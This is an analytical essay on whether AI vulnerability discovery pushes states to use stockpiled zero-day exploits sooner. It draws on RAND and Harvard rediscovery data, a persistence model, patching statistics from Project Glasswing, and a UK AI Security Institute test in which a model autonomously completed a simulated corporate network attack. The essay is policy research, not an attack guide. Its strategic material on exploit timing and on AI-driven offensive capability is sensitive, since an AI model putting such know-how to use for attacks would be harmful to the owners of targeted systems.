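# AI Discovery of Software Vulnerabilities and the Incentive to Use Cyber Capabilities Early

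## What a cyber capability is and why it expires

A cyber capability is a means of getting into someone else's computer systems to spy on, disrupt or damage them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminals all hold such capabilities. Many of the most valuable ones depend on a mistake in a piece of software that its maker has not noticed. Once the maker fixes the mistake and the owners of the target computers install the fix, such a capability stops working on those computers, even if its holder never used it.

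AI systems now find such mistakes in large numbers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, which a reader of the announcement posted on an online forum that month, raises the worrying possibility that agencies and hackers who hold secret flaws will expect to lose them soon and so want to use them while they still work. If states reasoned this way, they might use cyber capabilities in smaller disputes than before, and two rivals might each hurry because of the other.

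### One exploit from discovery to uselessness

In an invented example, a company sells a remote-access gateway, a device that lets an organisation's staff reach its internal network from home. In one release, a programmer makes a mistake that lets a stranger get past the login page. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Nobody notices it for three years, until a researcher at a state's cyber command finds it.

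To use the vulnerability, the command needs an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of it. The researcher spends some weeks writing one. The exploit opens the gateway, but taking full control of a machine only makes an effect possible, as Herr and Armbrust stress in *Milware*. The effect comes from a payload, the code that then runs inside the system and, for example, copies the mail or wipes the disks. The command also needs access, a route by which the exploit can reach its target. Here the target is a rival state's ministry, which owns the same model of gateway and leaves it reachable from the internet. The US National Academies also say that any successful cyberattack requires a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload.

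At this stage the exploit is a zero-day. The "zero" is the number of days the software's maker has known about the flaw, according to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the American research institute RAND. The term is used loosely. The RAND study itself includes every vulnerability that has no public patch. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps software makers and the people who find flaws deal with them, lists "zero day" among the ambiguous terms that need a formal definition. The narrower sense, a flaw the maker does not know about, is more useful for questions of timing, because a maker who knows may already be working on a repair.

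Eight months later an analyst at a security firm independently finds the same flaw, an event called rediscovery or a collision. The analyst follows the custom of coordinated disclosure, telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes how finder and maker usually negotiate the date, publish together, and leave out details that would help someone build an attack. The maker releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known and has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it on every gateway whose owner has not installed the patch. The ministry installs it after three weeks. The exploit no longer serves the command's purpose, though it would still open gateways at many less careful organisations.

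Many cyber capabilities, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails, do not depend on a secret vulnerability. The political scientist Max Smeets writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that mature cyber commands and intelligence agencies still rely mainly on known exploits. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes known flaws and slow patching as central to attacks on companies too, although Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. The argument about early use therefore concerns a minority of capabilities, but holders manage these most carefully. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe FOXACID, a US National Security Agency system that matched exploits to targets and kept the most valuable exploits for the most important targets.

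### Three ways of losing a capability

The command lost its exploit because a stranger found the flaw and the maker fixed it. Using the exploit could also have exposed the flaw. If the command had used it to wipe the ministry's disks, investigators would have looked for the way in, and the gateway would have been an obvious place to start. Or the ministry might have switched to another company's gateways to save money, and the exploit would have failed there even though the flaw was still secret.

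Losses of this last kind, where the target merely changes its systems, get less attention than they deserve. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) points out that routine updates and upgrades can remove a vulnerability by accident, and that a change of settings can cancel a weapon's effect or expose it. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues for the programme that buys such weapons, collected the release dates of products in nine categories. Minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Not every update touches the flaw that a given exploit needs, so these intervals measure how often a capability is at risk, not how long it lasts.

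The holder of a cyber capability decides whether to use it, but cannot control whether someone else finds the vulnerability or a targeted ministry buys different software. The case for early use depends on this risk of losing the capability unused. If only use could destroy it, the holder would lose nothing by waiting and could sensibly save it for a grave occasion. Models of timing therefore treat the two risks separately, using stealth for the chance that a capability survives use and persistence for the chance that it survives if left unused.

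### Why a capability can work more than once

Hall and Rowe, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, distinguish single-use cyberweapons, which stop working because someone used them, from perishable ones, which gradually lose their effect even if nobody does. They object that many writers conflate the two properties by describing cyberweapons as single-shot devices that are finished once the victim patches. Hall's earlier *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability* (2017) had also conflated them, defining "perishable" as the loss that follows first use. In its broad sense, perishability covers loss with time, use and disclosure.

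Their main point is that a used weapon keeps working until several steps are complete. The victim has to notice the attack, which may take a long time if the effects are subtle. Someone must then find the vulnerability behind it, often by taking apart code designed to leave few traces. The software's maker must write a patch, which may take days or weeks, and test it to make sure it does not break other systems or open new holes. Finally, every affected user must install it. Until then, the attacker can strike the same target again or attack others.

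This interval can be long. Hall and Rowe cite work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, who in 2012 searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that predated the public disclosure of the flaw. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The shortest period was 19 days and the longest about 30 months. Many systems may remain vulnerable even after a public patch. Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploits in March 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue in May, and a scan in July still found 50,000 vulnerable systems.

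Hall and Rowe expect reusing cyberweapons to remain difficult. Cases like WannaCry depend on careless system owners, and a military planner who needs a particular system to fail on a particular day cannot count on carelessness. A weapon built for a dramatic effect on a specific target also draws the attention that shortens its life. So although cyberweapons are not always single-use, those meant for the kind of attack that states would save for a crisis often are.

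### Why some capabilities last longer than others

The length of each of these steps varies from one capability to the next. In *A Matter of Time* (2018), Smeets calls cyberweapons transitory, meaning that their ability to cause harm is temporary, and offers six propositions about why some are more transitory than others. The technical causes are the type of vulnerability, the access and the payload. The others depend on the attacker and the defender.

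The payload most clearly affects how long a capability lasts. One that brings down a whole system alerts the victim quickly, while one that quietly copies files may go unnoticed for a long time. Each additional target is another chance of discovery, though a large pool of targets also contains more owners who never patch. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), reporting on the RAND study, describes vulnerabilities that can persist, including "immortal" flaws in code that nobody maintains and "zombies" that a patch has removed from new versions but not from old ones. An attacker who gains access by tampering with hardware before delivery has a foothold that is hard to find, but also hard to install and replace.

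An attacker's incentive to use an exploit early depends partly on how they obtained it. Smeets's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the CIA had bought four of the fourteen exploits it held for Apple's iOS, according to files WikiLeaks published in 2017. A seller may supply the same exploit to several customers, and one careless customer can ruin it for the rest. Smeets compares this to overfishing and says it encourages "use it or lose it" behaviour. This incentive predates AI vulnerability discovery, since shared ownership alone can produce it.

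Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers. A likely reason is that replacing lost capabilities takes a staff of researchers and a steady budget. The RAND study for the Marine Corps suggests that keeping at least five working weapons would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about how long vulnerabilities last. Smeets also suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may help explain why states deploy them less than tools for spying.

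### Expiry and secrecy

The political scientists Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a new tank or missile still works after an opponent learns about it, but a clandestine capability may not work at all. States therefore show off conventional weapons at parades, air shows and missile tests, whereas a rival that sees a specific exploit learns what to repair. Neuman and Poznansky (2016) go so far as to say in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* that displaying a cyber weapon sacrifices it forever.

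Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, thinks this is exaggerated. Developing and applying a patch takes weeks, which may be longer than a military crisis lasts. Three months after a large Russian intrusion into US federal networks was discovered in late 2020, the government could say only that it had "largely" removed the intruders. Healey concedes that a revealed capability fades fastest when it threatens one narrow, well-defended target. So an exploit, unlike a missile shown on parade, starts to lose its value once a rival sees it, at a speed that depends on the rival.

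Expiry differs from this loss through exposure. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept the method secret for fear of countermeasures. A spy ring betrayed the method, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. Good security might have preserved that advantage for longer. The cyber command in the invented example kept its secret and still lost its exploit, because secrecy could not stop a third party from independently finding the same flaw in a commercial product that anyone could examine.

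The holder of a fading capability also has trouble turning it into political advantage. Neuman and Poznansky suggest that a state could "burn" a vulnerability by privately revealing it to its rival, to prove that it has better ones in reserve. Only a state with a large arsenal can give one up this way. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they can duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. A lone zero-day in patchable software meets neither condition. Its holder can use it, report it to the software's maker, or keep it and risk losing it.

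### The argument for early use in five premises

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026), who heads the security company Margin Research, gives the industry's version of the argument. She coins the word "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that the holder must assume the exploit won't last long. A half-day is as valuable as any other zero-day, but only briefly, so she considers rapid production and deployment critical. Her evidence is the steep rise in publicly recorded flaws, though she grants that these do not correspond one for one to usable exploits. Extending her argument to a danger between states requires five premises.

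1. *AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw.* The premise is about overlap. A thousand discoveries in other products leave the gateway flaw exactly as secret as it was.

2. *Finding leads to fixing on the targets that matter.* The finder has to tell the maker, the maker has to release a patch, and the ministry has to install it. A criminal or a rival service that finds the flaw may prefer to keep quiet.

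3. *Unused capabilities therefore expire sooner.* This follows if AI does raise the rate of rediscovery and the repairs do reach the targets. It has to hold for the capabilities that states actually keep, which may differ from the general run of software flaws.

4. *A holder who expects expiry gains by using the capability earlier, at lower stakes.* This is use pressure, and it would exist even if the holder had no armed rival. The holder weighs what the capability would achieve today against the chance that a more important occasion arrives while it still works. The ease of replacing it and the likely retaliation also enter the calculation.

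5. *Between rivals this becomes pressure to act first.* First-use pressure is a further incentive, which arises when waiting risks being struck first or losing the capability to the other side's action. It depends on what each state believes about the other's arsenal and haste, and on whether striking early would actually weaken the other's ability to strike.

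## How often others find the same flaw, before AI and with it

The first premise is that AI makes other people more likely to find a flaw that a state is keeping secret. Testing it requires knowing how often this happened when people did most of the searching. Governments do not publish their stocks of exploits, so researchers have had to estimate the rate from other data. In 2017 RAND estimated that others find about 6% of such flaws each year, while a team at Harvard put the rate at 11% to 22% for most of the software it examined. A state that loses 6% of its exploits a year has little reason to use them early, but at around 20% it may have some.

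### A private arsenal, 2002 to 2016

RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied files that outsiders rarely see, from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart consider its stock fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. Their data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and exclude another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive.

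For each exploit, the researchers looked for a birth date, when BUSBY decided that a flaw was worth an exploit, and a death date, when an outsider made the flaw public. To find the death dates, analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as dead even if someone had posted it as an ordinary bug without noticing the security problem. The search missed outsiders who found a flaw and kept quiet, so others may have known about some of the flaws that RAND counted as alive.

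Many exploits were still alive when data collection ended in March 2016, and leaving them out would have understated how long exploits last. RAND handled this with the methods medical researchers use for patients who outlive a trial. For the 127 exploits with a known birth date and a clear status, the estimated average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter were dead within about 1.5 years, half were dead within about five, and a quarter were still alive after 9.5 years.

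Ablon and Bogart could not predict where in this wide range a given exploit would fall. They found no statistically significant differences in lifespan by type of flaw, platform, kind of exploit, or whether the source code was public, though some of the categories were very small. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from others had a shorter average life, 1.4 years.

RAND also considered an agency that reviews its stock at intervals and discards whatever has become public. The median share discarded was 5.76% with yearly reviews and 0.87% with reviews every 90 days. Over the 14 years, about 40% of the stock became public. A rediscovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

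### From average life to yearly persistence

For questions of timing, the chance of surviving one more year is more useful than an average life. If the danger of discovery is the same every day, an exploit with an average life of L years dies at a steady rate of 1/L per year. Cut the year into m short periods, and its chance of surviving each one is about 1 − 1/(Lm). Its chance of surviving all of them is that number multiplied by itself m times. As the periods shrink, the product approaches

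P = e^(−1/L)

where e is about 2.718 and P is the persistence, the chance that an unused capability still works a year from now.

| Average life (L) | Persistence over one year (P) | Chance of surviving three years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (RAND's estimate) | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3.5 years | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 year | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Half a year | 0.14 | 0.002 |

Under RAND's estimate, a state can save an exploit for a crisis some years away and expect better than even odds that it will still work. It could not plan that far ahead if exploits lasted only one year.

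The formula assumes that a new exploit and a ten-year-old one are equally likely to die next year. RAND chose this assumption because it seemed to fit the data, and it fits the later years well. It predicts that a quarter of exploits outlive 9.6 years, almost exactly what the data show. It fits the early years less well, predicting that the first quarter will be dead after 2.0 years, when in BUSBY's stock they were dead after 1.5. The data imply a yearly persistence of about 0.83 in the first year and a half and about 0.89 over the next three and a half.

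A likely reason is that any stock contains some flaws that are easy to find and some that are hard to find. Others find the easy ones early, so the flaws that remain are mostly hard to find, and a holder whose exploit has lasted five years has some reason to think it will stay undiscovered. This assumes that the searchers stay the same. If a much better searcher arrives, the exploit's five years are only weak evidence that it will last another year.

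The formula also assumes that exploits die independently, but they can die in clusters. Many vulnerability researchers told RAND that when someone publishes a flaw, others rush to search the same part of the code. A holder with three exploits in one component may therefore lose them all in a month.

The 0.87 figure is also limited to loss through public discovery. RAND left out exploits that stopped working because the maker had rewritten the code for other reasons, yet the researchers it interviewed believed that code changes disable more exploits than rediscovery does. The true persistence of an unused exploit was therefore probably lower than 0.87 even before AI.

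An average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13% a year, but the same study reports 5.76%. The lower figure is for the median year, so it doesn't reflect how high losses were in the worst years. Losses varied so much that their standard deviation (6.79 points) exceeded the median. The stock used to calculate the 5.76% also included exploits that the survival estimate left out, such as those with an uncertain status. The 13% is the better guide for timing because it uses the whole life of each exploit.

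### How often two people report the same bug

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records of reported bugs to count how many serious flaws at least two different parties had reported. If one of ten recorded flaws has a second, independent report, the rediscovery rate is 10%, however many more reports that flaw receives.

| Software | Period | Flaws examined | With a second report | Rate |
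|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected from the paper's first version, which put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automated testing system had filed many of the Chrome duplicates itself. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the flaws that were reported again were reported within a month of the first report.

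The method probably undercounts rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, nobody gains by reporting the flaw again, so the count effectively stops there. Software makers also do not always record a second finder. OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a severe flaw that went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other in 2014. The count can also be too high, because people who hunt bugs for rewards sometimes submit the same flaw under several names.

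### Why the two rates differ

Within three months of the first discovery, RAND's rediscovery rate is below 1%, while Herr and colleagues at Harvard found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. Much of this gap comes from the flaws each team studied. The Harvard team used flaws that people had reported to the software's maker, which are disproportionately the easier ones to find. RAND used flaws that skilled specialists had chosen for exploits, often in code that others had already searched. The rewards firm Bugcrowd told the Harvard team that second reports were least common for its most severe category, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next most severe. If the flaws that agencies want are harder to find than the average serious bug, others should rediscover them even less often.

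The studies also compare different pairs of finders. In the Harvard data, any two people who report the same Chrome bug count as a rediscovery, and such people often use similar tools and seek the same rewards. RAND measured the overlap between a private group, BUSBY, and the public, and suggests it was small because the two look for different flaws with different techniques. RAND would have preferred to compare two rival states' arsenals but could not get the data. Such rivals might overlap more than BUSBY and the public did, since they want the same targets.

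Herr and colleagues think RAND's rate is too low, but they write that they cannot say what their own rates imply for an intelligence agency's stock of vulnerabilities. The only public evidence about such a stock comes from US National Security Agency tools leaked by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. One of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been discovered and patched. That 20% rate is weak evidence because the sample is small and the leakers selected it.

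RAND's estimate is the better one for a state's secret exploits before AI. The Harvard estimate becomes relevant if AI changes how people search, because it describes what happens when many people examine the same popular product with the same tools. It counts a flaw as rediscovered when two parties find it with the same testing program, since attackers can use that program too. An AI model that anyone can rent is a tool of this kind, so AI could move the flaws that states hold from the conditions RAND studied towards those Harvard studied.

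### The pool of findable flaws

A simple model can estimate how much a surge in discoveries threatens a particular exploit. Suppose a product contains N flaws that people could find with the tools available at the time, and people other than the exploit's holder find n of them in a year. If each flaw is equally likely to be found, the chance that they find the holder's flaw is n/N, and its persistence over that year is 1 − n/N.

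Suppose the remote-access gateway in the invented example contains 200 findable flaws, of which outsiders find 10 a year. The cyber command that secretly holds one of the 200 has a 5% chance of losing it each year. If AI lets outsiders find 100 a year, the chance rises to 50%. If the gateway instead contains 10,000 findable flaws, the same tenfold increase raises the chance from 0.1% to 1%, which the command can ignore.

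| Case | Findable flaws (N) | Outsiders find per year (n) | Chance of collision (n/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse flaws, before AI | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Sparse flaws, with AI | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Dense flaws, before AI | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Dense flaws, with AI | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| AI makes more flaws findable | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

Nobody knows N for real products. RAND cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. A reviewed product with a million lines could therefore have 30 to 2,000 bugs, only some of which would be vulnerabilities. In 2014, Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the Harvard study, argued that vulnerabilities are plentiful, while the security analyst Dan Geer argued that they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. RAND's low overlap fits either view, because it could mean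 that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find.

AI may also enlarge N by exposing flaws that no earlier method could reach. In the last row of the table, AI multiplies both n and N by ten, and the average chance of collision stays at 5%. The risk is higher for a state's old stock, because those flaws belong to the 200 that people could already find without AI. Suppose that 60 of the 100 new discoveries fall among those 200, because they are easier to find, and 40 fall among the 1,800 that only AI can reach. Others then have a 30% chance of finding the flaw behind an old exploit within the year, but only about a 2% chance of finding one that only AI can reach. AI would therefore shorten the life of the existing arsenal while supplying replacements that last longer.

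Assuming that every flaw is equally likely to be found also leaves out the effect of searching in similar ways. Suppose half of the gateway's 200 flaws are easy to find, and outsiders find 90 of the 100 easy ones and 10 of the 100 hard ones. If the command searches the same way, 90% of its stock consists of easy flaws, and the chance that outsiders also find a given one is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the command concentrates on what others neglect, so that 90% of its stock is hard flaws, the chance falls to 18%, even though outsiders still find 100 flaws in total. The chance of rediscovery therefore depends partly on whether different AI models tend to find the same bugs, which may well happen if they learned from the same public code and bug reports.

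Running two models over the same code would help to measure how often they find the same flaws and to estimate how many flaws the code contains. If one model finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 16 appear on both lists, then the second model has found 16% of the first model's flaws. If the two search independently, the second has probably found about 16% of all the flaws, which gives an estimated total of 80/0.16, or 500. If they search in similar ways, they will share more flaws than chance would produce, and the estimate will be too low. A state could test its own stock of secret flaws by checking how many a new model finds unaided.

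### What AI has found so far

AI has clearly raised n. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from an American think tank, traces the rise. An AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024. Through most of 2025, reported AI discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software, and two months later Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands.

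The broadest public measurement is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. It found that monthly disclosures in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Intelligence services want flaws that let them run code on a target remotely. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that these made up half of the flaws Google's researchers identified as probably found by AI, and 26% of the others.

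The difference is less striking in Google's own risk ratings, which put 39% of the probable AI discoveries at low risk and 58% at medium, against 69% and 28% for the rest. That leaves about 3% above medium in each group, so AI has shifted discoveries from low risk to medium without raising the share rated higher. Google's researchers think the shift is largely because people point the AI tools at critical infrastructure and sensitive boundaries between systems. They also warn that the public record understates AI's part, because the catalogue has no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix the flaws AI finds without registering them (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

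None of these figures counts collisions. Only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 have been seen in attacks, and probably no one ever held most of the rest for use in an attack. The number disclosed has also been growing for years with little contribution from AI. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article about the same research on the news site The Record, cites US government figures showing that yearly submissions to the catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

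Still, the persistence formula gives a sense of scale. If the doubling of disclosures had doubled the death rate of the exploits that states hold, RAND's average life would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and yearly persistence from 0.87 to 0.75. An average life of one year would require a sevenfold rise in the death rate, and half a year a fourteenfold rise. The public figures do not show a rise that large across software as a whole, though it is easier to believe for a few products that AI has searched hard.

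Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox in 2026. The Harvard team had counted 1,119 Firefox vulnerabilities of every severity from 2012 to 2016, or about 224 a year, so a single model found more than a typical year's worth from that period. The two counts may define a flaw differently, but for anyone who held a secret Firefox flaw, the risk that someone else would find it clearly rose. The size of the increase depends on how many findable flaws Firefox had. If it had 1,000, an average one had a 27% chance of being among the 271, and if it had 10,000, the chance was under 3%. Firefox's makers and outside researchers had already searched the code for many years, so finding 271 more suggests that the browser had more flaws than people supposed.

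In April Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. RAND had noted that some exploits may last a long time only because nobody looks for that sort of flaw any more. A model that can search old code cheaply removes that protection, so the longest-lived quarter of a state's stock of exploits may be more exposed to AI than its age suggests.

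Complex exploits are also more exposed, because an exploit that uses several flaws in sequence fails when any one of them is fixed. Breaking into a modern browser usually takes several flaws, and in one of Anthropic's tests Mythos chained four. If each of four flaws independently has a 90% chance of lasting the year, the chain has a 66% chance.

### The half-day

This uneven picture supports a narrow version of d'Antoine's half-day idea better than a broad one. She says that many of the best exploit writers now work for AI companies and help train models on the targets they know best, which are the most popular products. She therefore calls a flaw in such a product "halfway to n" before anyone has written an exploit for it.

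She adds a risk that the pool model leaves out. A researcher who uses a commercial AI model to find a flaw has revealed it to a tool someone else owns, which could spoil the exploit from the start. A buyer may also find that the exploit duplicates one it already has, or that a rival customer has it too.

Her evidence is the rise in disclosures, which does not measure how long any exploit lasts. Her firm works in offensive cyber research, so she knows the trade well, but she also has a commercial interest in customers who buy quickly and often. Her definition of a half-day does not include a specific lifespan, and the half-year in the table above is only an illustration.

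Her argument also reverses an older rule of thumb. A former manager of exploit developers told RAND that the best sign that a flaw would have a long life was that other researchers had already examined the area thoroughly, and other researchers agreed. A flaw that survives a thorough search is usually hard to find. Under the half-day argument, heavy scrutiny is a sign of a short life. Both can be right, because people's failure to find a flaw suggests that it is hard for people to find, but it may not stay hard to find for long if models that improve every few months keep searching.

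The definition applies only to software that AI searches heavily, and many targets that matter in a war run on other software. IAPS observes that the first large AI effort to find and fix flaws concentrated on operating systems and business software and seemed to leave out the major makers of equipment that runs power grids and factories. A state may therefore hold browser exploits that last for months and industrial exploits that last for years, and only the browser exploits are half-days.

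### Replacing what is lost

How much a lost exploit matters also depends on the holder's ability to replace it. A state that wants to keep K working exploits with an average life of L years needs K/L new ones a year. To keep five, it needs about three new ones every four years if exploits last 6.9 years, RAND's average, five a year if they last one year, and ten a year if they last six months.

Even before AI, a well-staffed agency could manage ten a year. RAND found that BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a finished exploit, and a month or less in 71% of cases. Finding the flaw generally took longer. AI speeds up both steps. Researchers have used models older than Mythos to produce sophisticated exploits in hours.

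IAPS argues that each zero-day is worth less if many actors find the same flaws. A state with enough computing power could respond by training and running its own AI systems to find flaws on demand in the software a target uses, instead of keeping a fixed inventory of zero-days. It would then lose little when any one exploit stopped working.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which IAPS summarises, give this idea some indirect support. The institute has models attack simulated networks built for practice. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly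 secured company networks by itself, though it failed on a separate network that imitated industrial equipment. Progress through a simulated attack does not prove that a model can find a new flaw on demand in a chosen product. A state's real target may also run software that the attacker cannot obtain and study beforehand.

Not every state can use the best models for this, and one that can may not want to show a flaw to someone else's tool, for the reason d'Antoine gives. A state can avoid this problem by running models with downloadable weights on its own computers, but Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that these models trail the best ones by about half a year. That lag is short compared with the 6.9 years that exploits used to last but long compared with the life of a half-day, so a state that depends on open models could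 lose exploits to searchers with better tools before it could replace them.

If a product has many flaws, outsiders are unlikely to find the one a state holds, and the state can easily find another. As flaws become scarcer, rediscovery becomes more likely and replacement harder, and once outsiders have found and fixed most of the flaws, there may be no replacement at all. AI therefore puts the most strain on a state whose exploits target heavily searched products with few flaws left, and whose search tools are behind those of the people fixing the flaws. A large number of AI discoveries in a product is weak evidence that few flaws remain, since it may show only that the product has many. A better sign would be each new model finding fewer serious flaws in the same code than the one before it.

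## Why a discovered flaw can stay usable: disclosure deadlines and patching

When someone else finds the flaw that a state's secret exploit uses, the exploit keeps working until the target's owner installs a fix. AI has sped up discovery far more than the later steps of reporting, checking, patching and installing, so a large rise in discoveries may cause a much smaller rise in lost exploits. The second and third premises of the argument for early use depend on the size of that difference.

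### From a finding to a fix

Project Glasswing provides the best public record of these steps. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected companies and vetted researchers access to Claude Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported a total of 23,019 findings in May. By 2 November the total was 37,966.

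| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including known ones and ones the maintainers may never fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
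| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which a fix appeared after the report |
| Public identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with or without a patch |

The top figure counts candidates, which are possible flaws that nobody has checked yet, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The outside firms have reviewed only about one in six candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. The rate may be lower for the rest, since Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings.

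Most findings stall at human review, where a person has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than a month later, Anthropic had roughly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

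Many confirmed flaws also go unreported for a time. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed reports had gone to maintainers, which leaves about 4,100. Some of those are duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners hold many real flaws they have lacked the capacity to report. While a flaw remains unreported, a state's exploit for it keeps working, and no disclosure deadline applies because the deadline is counted from the report.

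To shorten the queue, Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check the reports themselves. One of these projects is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, tallied curl's response in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of 34 published reports, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

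Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by November, or 12%. In late May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to dashboard figures in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). The share has doubled, but repair is still slow. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by late May, more than 60% of those flaws would have remained unpatched over five months later. The true unpatched share could be lower, because Anthropic has since found that many of its reports were duplicates.

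Software makers fixed flaws much faster under an earlier programme, Google's Project Zero. The team looks for zero-days in widely used software and publishes the details of each flaw after a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 reports since February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of these within 90 days and another 238 within a two-week grace period. The team sent roughly 430 careful reports a year, many of them to large companies with paid security staff.

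### Disputed counts, and fixes that nobody counts

Garrity counts 217 fixes for Glasswing, and Anthropic counts 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, attributes the difference to definitions. Anthropic's count includes every flaw that maintainers patched after a report, whether or not they replied, whereas Garrity's includes only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings.

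The ledger's 1,670 duplicates do not measure how often outsiders rediscovered flaws, though Garrity also cites them as a sign that other people found and fixed flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, and usually marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats a bug that others already knew about. The duplicates do suggest that repeated searches with related models often reach the same bug, although one bug can also cause several crashes that look different at first.

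A bigger limitation of the 12% figure is that it covers only open-source software. A company that searches its own product can fix the flaws it finds without having to persuade anyone outside. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, and that Oracle's fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier. Google's own staff reported most of the flaws it fixed in a recent Chrome update. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

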